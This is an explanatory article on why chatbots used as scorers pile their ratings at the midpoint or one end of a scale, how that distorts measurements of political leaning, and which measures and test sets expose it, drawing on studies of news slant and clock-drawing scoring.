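# Why chatbot scorers favour the midpoint or one end of a scale, and how that distorts measurements of leaning

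## How chatbots score content, and what a concentrated set of scores looks like

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can rate how far an article leans left or right, how toxic a comment is, or how warm or hostile a speech sounds. Researchers and companies collect thousands of these ratings and treat them as measurements. A chatbot used this way is a *scorer*. Some scorers give a few answers far more often than the texts warrant, and this *concentration* can distort any result computed from the scores. In political work, the favoured answer is usually the neutral midpoint, though some scorers favour a value at one end of the scale.

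The practice has reached the leading journals. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers published in eight of these journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 papers in which researchers prompted a language model for quantitative measurements. These papers contained 50 such measurements, and researchers most often used them in the paper's main analysis. Studies of AI systems rely on chatbot scorers even more heavily. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a chatbot graded 12,318 pairs of answers for political even-handedness, and *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) averages the stance scores of three chatbots on a scale from -3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). Companies use chatbot scorers too. At the analytics firm Dimension Labs, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*,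 had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read about 10,000 comments from baseball fans and estimate, from 0 to 10, how each fan had rated the day.

### From a text to a recorded number

Researchers who use a chatbot to score content write a prompt for it, and they often copy the format of G-Eval, a method for grading machine-written summaries that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) built at Microsoft and described in *G-EVAL*. The G-Eval prompt states the task, defines the quality to rate (coherence, say), sets a scale from 1 to 5, lists the steps to follow, includes the article and its summary, and ends with a form that has a blank next to the word "Coherence". A political version uses an article and a scale from far left to far right. Many researchers leave out the definition. For 29 of the 50 measurements that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers only named the concept in a word or short phrase, so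 the scores depended on how the model interpreted "offensive" or "left-wing".

The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, including each number on the scale. Usually the software keeps only one answer, either the most probable or a weighted random draw. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an AI safety study in which GPT-4o grades replies from 0 to 100, instead records the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In its example, a model gives 60% to "30" and 40% to "40", so the most probable answer is 30 but the weighted average is 34. Keeping only the most probable answer can by itself concentrate the scores. If the midpoint is narrowly the most probable answer for each of 70 different texts, all 70 receive the midpoint.

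Researchers still have to extract the score from the chatbot's reply, which may put it inside a sentence or leave it out. Only four of the 27 papers explained their method. Some matched text strings automatically, one took the most likely token from a list of permitted answers, and one used human coders. Teams also handled missing scores differently. One discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the request until the model produced a number. Desai and colleagues point out that either choice can bias the results if the texts that draw refusals differ from the rest.

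Reading the probabilities directly can also mislead. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed models a multiple-choice question that ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case the small model Qwen3-4B put practically all its probability on the letter A, and the five numbers together received about five trillionths. Software that looks only at the permitted answers scales those tiny probabilities up to total 100% and records a forecast anyway. When allowed to write freely, the model answered A and then gave its forecast, 50. Across three Qwen3 models, the recorded forecasts predicted readers' success no better than chance. An odd-looking set of scores may therefore come from the software that reads the answer, and be a poor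 guide to how the model would have rated the texts.

### Four patterns in a hundred articles

Take 100 invented articles, and suppose that expert readers have placed 20 of them at each of five points, from -2 (far left) through 0 (centre) to +2 (far right). This is a *signed scale*, with zero in the middle and negative numbers on one side. The experts' placements are the *reference labels*, the ratings against which to compare a scorer's answers. Three faulty scorers might sort the same articles like this:

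| | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Centre collapse | 5 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Endpoint compression | 2 | 38 | 20 | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| One-end pile-up | 70 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 2 | -1.46 |

*Centre collapse* means labelling texts neutral or centrist when the reference labels place them to one side. In this example, the scorer's *neutral share*, the percentage of texts it places at the neutral point, is 70%, while the experts' is 20%. Even if those 70 articles include all 20 that the experts rated centrist, the other 50 are ones the experts rated as leaning left or right. The average does not change, because the errors on the left and right cancel out.

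A high neutral share does not prove collapse. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four chatbots judge the same encyclopedia articles about politicians for bias, and the neutral shares ran from 25% to 86.9%. They had no human ratings of the articles, so nobody can say which chatbot's share was most accurate. If the hundred items in the invented example had been weather reports and court schedules, 70 zeros might have been too few.

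*Endpoint compression* means avoiding the highest and lowest points of a scale and using the points next to them instead. In the table, 18 of the 20 far-left articles have moved one step in to -1, and 18 far-right ones have moved to +1. Each side still has 40 articles, so a researcher can tell which way a text leans just as well as before, but can barely tell a moderate newspaper from a radical one.

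The clearest evidence for compression comes from medicine. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave chatbots 597 clock faces drawn by older people, a common test for cognitive impairment, with about 100 drawings at each level from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved 5. Some error towards the centre is unavoidable at the ends of the scale, since a drawing that deserves 0 cannot score lower. But an image model the team trained on such drawings made these errors less often (25.6%, against 34.0% for GPT-5). GPT-5 could also award a 5, but it gave one to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and only 22 that deserved a 5. The usual summary figure does not reveal this pattern, because 92% of GPT-5's scores were within one point of the human rating, about the same as the trained model's.

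Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. Their chatbot's scores averaged 1.2 points too high for fans who had rated their day 0 to 2, and 0.76 points too low for those who had rated it 9 or 10. Scoring each comment three times would not have exposed the problem, since 87% of the comments got the same score every time. Part of the gap may not be error, because a fan can give the day a 10 and then complain about the price of parking, and the chatbot scored only the written comment.

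A *one-end pile-up* gives most texts a value at or near the same end of the scale. This does shift the average, here to -1.46, so a perfectly even collection of articles would appear to lean far to the left. An extreme case appears in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), where GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from one system the top score for consistency, 5 out of 5. Because the scores did not vary, the researchers could not compute a correlation with the human ratings.

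The remaining pattern is *heaping*, which means using only a few favoured numbers, anywhere on the scale. If the hundred articles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a heaping scorer might answer only 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80. Mild heaping distorts scores little, since rounding to the nearest ten shifts a score by five points at most. The distortion is greater when whole stretches of the scale go unused. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reports on 64,000 ratings that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to summaries on a scale from 1 to 100. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than 92, there were smaller peaks at other round numbers, and the models almost ignored everything from 1 to 60. The scores were therefore both heaped and concentrated towards the top of the scale. Heaping can also occur on short scales. *Measuring Scalar Constructs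 in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 out of 9.

### What psychologists already knew about human raters

Human raters do much of this too, and psychologists have complained about it for a century. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the complaints back to Kingsbury, who in 1922 described raters' "fear of making distinctions". In 1929 Kneeland wrote of "lenient" raters, who score nearly everyone well above the midpoint, and in 1931 Ford added "severe" raters, who give mostly low scores. Later textbooks used the term *central tendency* for a reluctance to give scores at either extreme.

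By 1980 these terms had become muddled, so Saal and colleagues proposed using "central tendency" only for ratings that cluster around the midpoint, and "restriction of range" for ratings that cluster anywhere. The distinction applies directly to chatbots. The usual check, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), detects a restricted range but doesn't show where the cluster sits. In the table above, the compressed scorer has a standard deviation of 0.96 and the one-end scorer 0.97, against 1.41 for the reference labels. The two faulty scorers are practically the same by that measure, but their averages are clearly different.

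Current work on exam marking also separates the two habits. *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2021) defines centrality as scores that cluster around the midpoint, and its opposite, extremity, as scores that shift towards the endpoints. Severity and leniency mean scoring consistently lower or higher than other raters or a benchmark. Centrality and severity were moderately correlated in one group of human markers and uncorrelated in another, so a rater who passes a check for one may still fail the other. The standard catalogue of such effects is *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003), and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) now applies the same methods to chatbots that mark essays.

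The borrowed idea of leniency makes sense on a scale from bad to good, but not on a left-right scale, where neither end is more generous. Many researchers also measured leniency as the distance between a rater's average score and the midpoint, which assumes that the people being rated are average. Saal and colleagues objected that employers select and train staff to be better than average. A collection of news articles may also lean one way overall, so an average score away from zero doesn't by itself show that the scorer is biased.

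Liu and colleagues noticed this pattern in chatbots while building G-Eval in 2023. On some tasks, one digit usually dominated the scores, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models mostly returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. The researchers warned that scores with so little variation and so many ties might track human judgement poorly. Stureborg and colleagues later linked the peaks at round numbers to people's own preference for such numbers, but left open how models acquire it.

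### What a neutral answer can mean

A neutral share can't be called too high until it is clear what the zeros stand for. A scorer may answer "neutral" because the text is balanced, like a report on a tax bill that gives both parties a fair hearing, or because it has no political content, like a football result. The scorer may also be unable to determine the leaning, as with a clipped quotation that could be ironic or an account of a council dispute in a town whose parties the model cannot identify. On a scale from -2 to +2 with no other answer available, all three kinds of text score 0. A neutral share of 70% could therefore come from an even-handed newspaper, its sports pages, or a scorer that could not determine the leaning.

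Vlahos and colleagues chose to measure balance and defined it in the prompt with eight criteria modelled on Wikipedia's neutrality rule. For example, a neutral article gives the significant viewpoints in proportion and takes no side. When they removed the definition and rescored 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings did not change. This is reassuring for encyclopedia entries about politicians, which nearly always have political content, but less so for a general news feed, which also includes non-political items such as football results.

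A balanced text does not always score zero. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three chatbot judges on control texts, using a scale on which positive numbers mean left. The left-leaning text averaged +50.1, the right-leaning one -62.3 and the balanced one +15.5, with the judges in close agreement on the balanced text. Because there was only one balanced text, the judges may have scored it too far left, or the text itself may have leaned slightly left.

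"Cannot tell" is the easiest meaning to separate, because a prompt can offer it as its own answer. Hong and colleagues allowed an empty rating where a comment held too little evidence, and the model used it for only 20 to 25 comments per run, under 0.3%. Those fans had just been asked to explain their own rating, so their comments seldom lacked evidence; political texts may well need the option more often. By contrast, the team in Desai and colleagues' survey that kept asking until it got a number recorded a score even for texts the model could not place, and those texts cannot be identified later from the scores alone.

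## Checking a set of scores for concentration

A bar chart of the scores is enough to show that a scorer favours one answer. To find out whether the texts warrant that answer, a researcher needs a test set of texts with trustworthy reference labels, in roughly equal numbers at every point of the scale.

A random sample of news would contain few texts at the ends of the scale, where compression occurs. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, trained a language model on expert ratings of single articles and applied it to about a million political articles that American outlets published in 2019. The scores centred on moderate values. Opinion pieces and national news were much more slanted than local or international reporting, so they are a good place to look for strongly slanted texts.

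Software can help with the search for partisan texts. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used a first classifier, not yet accurate enough for the study itself, to choose another 450 articles deliberately instead of at random. The chatbot under test shouldn't do this search, because it would fill the ends of the scale with texts it already recognises as partisan and leave out the partisan texts it wrongly calls neutral.

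About 100 texts per scale point is a reasonable sample size. If a scorer gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 20 texts per scale point, it is about 22 percentage points, which is too wide to compare two prompts unless their accuracy differs greatly.

### Measures that need only the scores

The chart should have one bar for each value the scorer can give, since bars that cover a range, such as 0 to 9, hide heaping. For scales that allow decimals, a cumulative curve works better. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) plots such curves for five chatbots, and the favoured values, such as the midpoint and whole numbers, appear as vertical steps.

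Two numbers summarise the chart. The *modal share* is the percentage of texts that receive the most common answer. The *effective number of values* also takes the other answers into account:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of texts at each value, and the sum runs over every value in use. A scorer that spreads its answers evenly over five points has an effective number of 5, and one that always gives the same answer has 1. For the centre-collapsed scorer in the invented example, with 5, 10, 70, 10 and 5 articles at the five points, the terms are 0.15, 0.23, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.15. They add up to 1.01, so the effective number is exp(1.01), or 2.7. The scorer's answers on the five-point scale are about as spread out as answers divided evenly over fewer than three points.

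The scorer's effective number should be compared with that of the reference labels on the same texts, which is 5 only if the set is balanced. Neither the effective number nor the modal share shows which answer the scorer favours. The one-end scorer in the same example has a modal share of 70% and an effective number of 2.6, practically the same as the centre-collapsed scorer, so the report should give the most common value along with its share.

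### Measures that use the reference labels

The next step is a table with the reference labels down the side and the scorer's answers across the top. The totals for the centre-collapsed scorer could come from individual answers like these:

| Reference label | Scored -2 | Scored -1 | Scored 0 | Scored +1 | Scored +2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 | -0.65 |
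| -1 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 | -0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0.30 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0.65 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers. Dividing each by its row total gives the accuracy at that point on the scale, which is 90% at the centre and 20% everywhere else. This difference isn't visible in the overall accuracy of 34%, which would rise if the test set contained more centrist articles.

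The *calibration slope* is how much the average score rises when the reference label rises by one point. A straight line through the five averages in the last column has a slope of 0.32, so a one-point difference in the labels becomes about a third of a point in the average scores. If a researcher instead predicts the labels from the scores, the same hundred articles give a slope of 1.07, which hides the compression.

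A slope below 1 can also come from random mistakes by the human raters. These make the labels vary more than the texts do, so even a perfect scorer would have a slope below 1. The remedy is to compute the slope for a second human rater, or another kind of scorer, on the same texts.

The last measure is the share of errors in which the score lies nearer the midpoint than the label does. Here it is 62 of 66, or 94%. The baseline is 40%, the share that random guessing would produce on this test set.

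The one-end column shows one of the three invented scorers. This scorer gives -2 to all 20 far-left articles and to fewer and fewer articles further right, down to 8 of the 20 on the far right.

| | Centre collapse | Endpoint compression | One-end pile-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 70%, at 0 | 38%, at -1 and at +1 | 70%, at -2 |
| Effective number of values | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Calibration slope | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
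| Accuracy from -2 to +2 | 20, 20, 90, 20, 20% | 10, 100, 100, 100, 10% | 100, 10, 10, 10, 10% |
| Errors towards the centre | 94% | 100% | 18% |

The accuracies distinguish the three better than any other single row, so they are the best choice for a researcher with time for only one measure. The slope is a poor guide to the type of fault because it is almost the same for centre collapse and a one-end pile-up.

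A balanced set shows how a scorer treats each kind of text, but its neutral share doesn't apply to a real collection. To estimate the share there, the rows must be reweighted by how common each kind of text is in that collection. Suppose that 60% of a newspaper's articles are centrist and 10% belong at each of the other four points. The centre-collapsed scorer would call 80% of them neutral. That is 20 points too high, compared with 50 on the balanced set, although the scorer itself is no better.

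### Control texts

Three control texts, one plainly left, one plainly right and one balanced, catch gross faults and take only an afternoon, while a balanced test set can take weeks to label. *PoliticsBench* used such texts to check its three judges, Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On its scale from -100 (right) to +100 (left), the two partisan texts scored 112 points apart, so the judges were clearly not scoring everything near the midpoint.

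The balanced text's score of +15.5 is harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that chatbot judges do not treat neutrality as the exact centre, but their scoring formula could explain the result just as well. The judges rated each text from 0 to 20 on ten traits, not on a left-right scale, and the formula converted five of these ratings into points for the left and five into points for the right. "Nuanced pragmatism", the habit of weighing competing values, counts towards the left, and "moral certainty" towards the right. A balanced text will naturally show a lot of the first and little of the second. If a judge gave it 20 and 0 on these two traits and the middle score of 10 on the other eight, the formula would return +18.75, even if the judge did not find the text left-wing.

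One text of each kind is too few to settle such questions. Several texts on different topics are better, and mirrored pairs, in which a writer swaps the parties and positions in a text, are better still. The two scores in a pair should have opposite signs and equal size. Some controls should also be only mildly slanted, because most partisan texts in a news collection are mild, and a scorer that recognises a party manifesto may still rate a slanted news report as neutral.

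### GPT-5 and the clock drawings

The clock-drawing study by Zhang and colleagues shows how these measures work together on real scores. The 597 test drawings came from a set of 63,351 images from a large American survey of people aged 65 and over. A score of 0 means the drawing is not recognisable as a clock, and a 5 means it is accurate. Between March and May 2026, the team gave the test drawings to four chatbots. They also trained image models on other drawings from the same survey, and no participant had drawings in both the training and test sets.

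GPT-5 does best among the chatbots on the usual summary figures. The last two columns use the study's screening cut-off, where a score of 3 or less is a sign of possible impairment.

| Rater | Average error, in points | Within one point | Drawings rated 4–5 that scored 4–5 | Drawings rated 0–3 that scored 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained image model | 0.52 | 91% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 81% | 88% |
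| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 45% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 28% | 99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 31% | 96% |

An older type of image network was off by 1.46 points on average, far more than any chatbot, even though it was trained on the same survey. GPT-5's endpoint compression doesn't show up in any of these columns, only in its accuracy at each score. Gemini gave the top mark even less often, to only 3 of the 100 best drawings.

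Gemini may also be harsh in general. It gave 3 or lower to 72% of the drawings rated 4 or 5, which reluctance to use the top score would not fully explain. A harsh rater would also give too many zeros, whereas one that compresses the scale would give too few. Zhang and colleagues found too few zeros from the chatbots, so compression is present, but it may not fully explain Gemini's low scores for the drawings rated 4 or 5.

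The other measures separate GPT-5 from the image model less clearly. GPT-5's calibration slope was only 0.049 lower (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). GPT-5 also had a higher rate of errors towards the centre (34.0%, against 25.6%), but the published test statistic fits these figures only if they are percentages of all 597 drawings, not of the errors. By the published averages, GPT-5 made roughly 340 errors in total and the image model roughly 250, and about six in ten of each model's errors were towards the centre. The comparison therefore does not show that GPT-5's errors are more likely than the image model's to be towards the centre.

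In neighbouring rows of the table, 34 of the drawings that GPT-5 scored 0 deserved a 0 and only 2 deserved a 1. Its zeros are reliable but too rare, as if its test for a 0 were too strict. It gave a 5 about as often to drawings that deserved a 4 as to those that deserved a 5, so its 5s carry almost no information about which of the two a drawing deserves. Zhang and colleagues take the undeserved 5s as evidence that GPT-5 can award the top mark and that the fault lies in its scoring habits, not its perception. But a rater that was merely reluctant to give a 5 would save its 5s for the best drawings. The figures fit better with a model that can't tell a 4 from a 5 by the human raters' standard, or with human raters who applied that standard inconsistently.

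The team then tested two new versions of the prompt. One added 30 scored example drawings, five for each score. The other removed the medical wording, in case references to cognitive screening were making the model's scores more cautious.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error, in points | Within one point | Worst drawings scored 0 | Best drawings scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
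| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Medical wording removed | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples more than doubled accuracy at the top and barely helped at the bottom, where GPT-5 still missed nearly 60% of the worst drawings. Removing the medical wording lowered accuracy at the top, the opposite of what we would expect if medical caution caused the errors. However, this change also removed scoring guidance, which may explain the drop. The original prompt told the model to act as a neuropsychology expert and apply the survey's published criteria, while the new one called it an expert in image quality and did not mention the criteria.

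Zhang and colleagues conclude that compression is intrinsic to current chatbots and not a product of the prompt. Two alternative prompts are limited evidence for that, particularly since one of them raised accuracy at the top of the scale by 30 points. The evidence that compression occurs is stronger, because GPT-5's errors also moved towards the centre on 386 paper drawings from a Thai clinic.

How much the compression matters depends on how the scores are used. With the cut-off at 3, turning a 0 into a 1 or a 5 into a 4 changes no screening decision. The compression would matter much more to a doctor who follows the same patient's drawings over several years.

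### When a centre answer is right

All the measures in the comparison table assume that each reference label describes the text itself, but in political work the label often describes the outlet that published it. A short factual report from a right-wing website is then labelled "right", and if a scorer correctly calls the report neutral, the measures count that as an error towards the centre.

Such errors can make a perfect scorer look like a clear case of centre collapse. Suppose a set of 100 articles has 40 from left-wing outlets, 20 from centrist ones and 40 from right-wing ones. If half of the partisan outlets' articles and all of the centrist outlets' articles are neutral, a perfect scorer would call 60 articles neutral. Only 20 have a centrist label, so the scorer's neutral share would appear three times too high, and all 40 of its apparent errors would be towards the centre.

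The figure of half is invented, but the evidence suggests that the slant of articles within an outlet is very mixed. Braghieri and colleagues found that about 70% of the variation in slant is between articles from the same outlet, and only 30% is between outlets. *Fair and Balanced?* (Budak, Goel and Rao, 2016) used 749 online judges to rate 10,502 political articles from 15 American outlets, including the partisan sites Daily Kos and Breitbart. It found that, political scandals aside, the major outlets covered politics in a largely nonpartisan way. Two outlets with opposite leanings can also publish the same wire story word for word, and a scorer would then have to give the same text two different answers to match the outlet labels.

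The most common source of labels for American news is the media-rating company AllSides. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from its site, each labelled left, centre or right, and say that each was labelled individually. Only 1,080 of the labels (3.11%) differ from the outlet's label, which they take as a sign that articles generally share their outlet's leaning. But if 70% of the variation lies within outlets, readers who judged each article separately should have disagreed with the outlet's label far more often.

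For practical purposes, the article labels are outlet labels, and AllSides' account of its methods also supports this. The company rates "each media outlet or writer" through blind surveys, editorial reviews, independent reviews, outside data and community feedback, and Baly and colleagues list the same steps as the process behind the article labels. The 3% of exceptions may come from ratings of individual writers or of opinion sections, which AllSides sometimes rates separately, according to its *Media Bias*. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), who tested nine models on the corpus in *Left, Right, or Center?*, call the labels a practical reference and not definitive ground truth.

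Baly and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on outlet labels can learn to recognise an outlet's style without learning to detect a leaning, so they removed the names of outlets and authors from the articles. They also describe a 2019 competition to detect extremely partisan news. The organisers supplied 754,000 articles with labels copied from the outlet and 1,273 labelled by hand, and the top systems did best when they trained on the hand-labelled articles alone.

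MBIC, a widely used set of 1,700 sentences from American news, has the same problem more severely. In *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) showed each sentence to ten online workers, who marked it as biased or impartial and as factual, opinionated or mixed. The workers did not mark it as left or right, and that label comes from published ratings of the eight outlets, three on the left (such as HuffPost), three on the right (such as Fox News) and two in the centre (Reuters and USA Today).

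The workers' judgements are no substitute, because their agreement on whether a sentence was biased was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 149 sentences had no majority either way. The sample is also skewed, because the researchers sought out biased sentences and used the two centrist outlets mainly for unbiased ones. When Jo and colleagues had models score the set, the models put between 44% and 67% of the sentences in the middle category, depending on the scale, compared with 19% of the labels. The models had been told to choose the midpoint whenever a text held no evidence of a leaning, so many of the midpoint scores that disagree with the labels may be correct.

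Even labels for single articles can use different definitions of the centre. In the corpus of Baly and colleagues, the centre means a centrist ideology and excludes articles with no political bias, such as sports reports. The coding instructions in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* tell coders to put every article without ideological bias at the centre and to ignore the views of people whom the author merely quotes. Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) distinguishes centrism, neutrality and balance, but an even-handed debate may still score near 0. Budak and colleagues averaged an article's treatment of the two parties, so an article that harshly criticised both equally would also score 0. The prompt has to use the same definition as the labels, or the comparison will count differences of definition as errors.

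A researcher can test a set of labels before relying on it. If nearly every article has the same label as its outlet, they are outlet labels, even if the documentation calls them something else. The researcher can then draw about 100 texts that the scorer called neutral and the labels placed to one side, hide the outlets' names, and have two or three people read them. If the readers agree with the scorer on most of these texts, the labels are at fault. Outlet labels are still a fair standard for averages over a whole outlet. When Braghieri and colleagues averaged their article scores by outlet, the results correlated at 0.87 with an established measure of outlet slant.

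## How current models label the politics of news

Kennedy and colleagues compared nine models current in late 2025 on 12,000 articles from the AllSides corpus, with equal numbers labelled left, center and right. They gave every model each article's headline and text, along with the same prompt and a few worked examples. The models had to choose one of the three labels, so they could not mark an article as having no political content.

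Random guessing would match the label a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it 48% of the time, and the weakest model did no better than guessing.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0% | 46.2% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 44.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 47% | 43.3% | about 4 |
| Grok 4 | 42.9% | 39.8% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 39.7% | 1.1 |
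| Qwen 3 14B | 39.6% | 38.0% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.3% | 28.9% | 8.4 |
| Phi 4 mini | 35.4% | 29.9% | 5.5 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 33.5% | 29.9% | 3.6 |

Macro-F1 is the average of three scores, one for each label. Each score combines the share of that label's articles the model found with the share of the model's uses of the label that were right. On a balanced set, macro-F1 equals accuracy if the model uses all three labels equally often, and is usually lower than accuracy if the model favours one. A model that always answered "center" on such a set would have an accuracy of 33.3% and a macro-F1 of 16.7%. The gap between the two is therefore a rough measure of how much a model favours one label, and DeepSeek's gap is easily the widest.

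The gap doesn't show which label a model favours. According to Kennedy and colleagues, all five models they class as commercial, including DeepSeek, gave "center" too often, though Claude and GPT-5 used the other two labels more than the rest did. They found a weaker tendency of the same kind in Ministral, Phi and Qwen, but Phi's wide gap suggests that its answers were no more evenly spread than Claude's. They contradict themselves on Llama, reporting a left-wing bias but describing its ratings as further right than the labels. Llama's narrow gap suggests that it used the three labels about equally.

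Except for DeepSeek, the commercial models largely agreed with one another. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected just because two models both answer "center" often, so these models must have sorted many of the same articles the same way. That is easier to explain if they respond to the same wording in the articles. Many of the labels, however, describe only the outlet.

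### How far the labels are to blame

Outlet labels probably lower every model's accuracy, but a model can still match more than 48% of them. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) gave the older GPT-4o full articles from the same corpus, without worked examples, and it matched 62% of the labels. A different mix of left, centre and right articles can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o also scored higher on measures that correct for chance, at about 0.47 out of 1 compared with Claude's 0.22.

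The prompt may explain part of it. Wang and colleagues defined the centre label as "publications that do not show significant political bias", which is close to what an outlet label records. Accuracy was 57% when they defined the labels by the news itself, in a prompt that also differed in other ways, and 68% when they listed the leanings of well-known outlets without telling the model which outlet published each article. A model can evidently do better on this corpus by guessing the outlet, and Kennedy and colleagues' ranking may partly measure that skill.

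GPT-4o rarely confused left with right. Its average error implies that about 4% of its answers were on the opposite side from the label. The other wrong answers, 34% of the total, called a partisan outlet's article centrist or a centrist outlet's article partisan.

Human readers have trouble with the same boundary. Wang and colleagues also showed 124 American online workers short snippets from 60 newer articles, a third from each kind of outlet. The workers' first judgements matched the outlet label 47% of the time, and the published precision and recall imply that they chose "center" for about 51% of the snippets. A model that calls half the texts centrist on a balanced set with outlet labels is therefore behaving much like ordinary readers.

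Two trained researchers matched 90% and 82% of the same labels, so an outlet's leaning is often visible even in a snippet. They also chose "center" more often than it appeared in the labels. Their high scores come from only 60 hand-picked articles, and they may have known that each story had a left, a centre and a right version. The workers were not told this.

The workers then saw a model's label and explanation and judged each snippet again. Their agreement with the model rose from 61% to 72%, and they became more confident whether or not the model's label matched the outlet's. They changed 14 of 186 judgements after a one-sentence explanation and 37 of 186 after a three-point explanation. People checking a scorer's neutral labels should therefore give their own labels before seeing the scorer's.

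### When people label the text itself

*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of outlet labels. Three researchers read news outlets' headlines and Facebook posts about the war in Gaza and chose one of seven labels for each, such as "biased against Palestine", "unbiased" and "unclear". GPT-5 matched their labels on 55% of 2,961 texts.

GPT-5's errors tended towards "unbiased" when the text was subtle or belonged to a rare category. This looks like centre collapse, but "unbiased" was also one of the two most common labels in the collection, and an uncertain classifier will often choose a common label. Banik and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5 chose "unbiased" overall, but they do report that a smaller model, RoBERTa, gave that label to 57% of the texts, compared with 41% for the human readers.

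The best evidence against a general tendency to score near the centre comes from a study of television news. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, used GPT-4o to score transcripts from six American networks from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), in segments of about 800 words, or roughly five minutes of speech. Three trained assistants rated 250 of these segments, and GPT-4o's scores correlated with their average at 0.92. The model agreed with the assistants about as well as they agreed with one another. Agreement was just as good on programmes broadcast after GPT-4o's training data ended, so memorisation doesn't explain it.

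A high correlation can hide compression, because scores squeezed towards 50 could still put the segments in the right order. Dutta and colleagues also report that the scores account for 83% of the variation in the human ratings. If they calculated this from the raw scores, as the figures suggest, then this figure and the correlation together put the calibration slope between roughly 0.7 and 1, compared with 0.32 for the invented centre-collapsed scorer. That would mean there is little compression here.

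The team trained a smaller network to imitate GPT-4o, which made it affordable to score 408,464 episodes. Over 90% of Fox News episodes scored outside the 40–60 range, compared with about 55% for MSNBC and 30% for CNN. The medians for ABC, CBS and NBC stayed between 49.5 and 50. These medians are believable because the same method gave Fox medians between 68 and 81.

Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the assistants about as well as GPT-4o did. But they differed in how widely they spread their scores, so two models that both match human ratings well can still rate different shares of the news as neutral.

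This study differs from Kennedy and colleagues' test in several ways. The assistants rated the segment, not the station, the scale had 101 points instead of three labels, and cable hosts state their views more openly than most reporters. The three-way choice is probably not the main obstacle, because when Dutta and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's scores into liberal, neutral and conservative and compared them with another team's human labels for television, the macro-F1 was 78%. The study shows that a chatbot can place openly partisan speech well away from the centre, but it is weaker evidence of how a chatbot would rate mildly slanted newspaper reports.

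### Different models, different centres

Without reference labels, the choice of model can decide the finding. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) had Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 label BBC and Guardian articles on two wars as left, centre or right, with no definitions. These are the results for articles about Russia and Ukraine that appeared during the war:

| | Gemini: centre | Gemini: left | DeepSeek: centre | DeepSeek: left |
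|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 83.9% | 11.5% | 53.7% | 33.0% |
| The Guardian | 62.2% | 32.9% | 42.9% | 48.7% |

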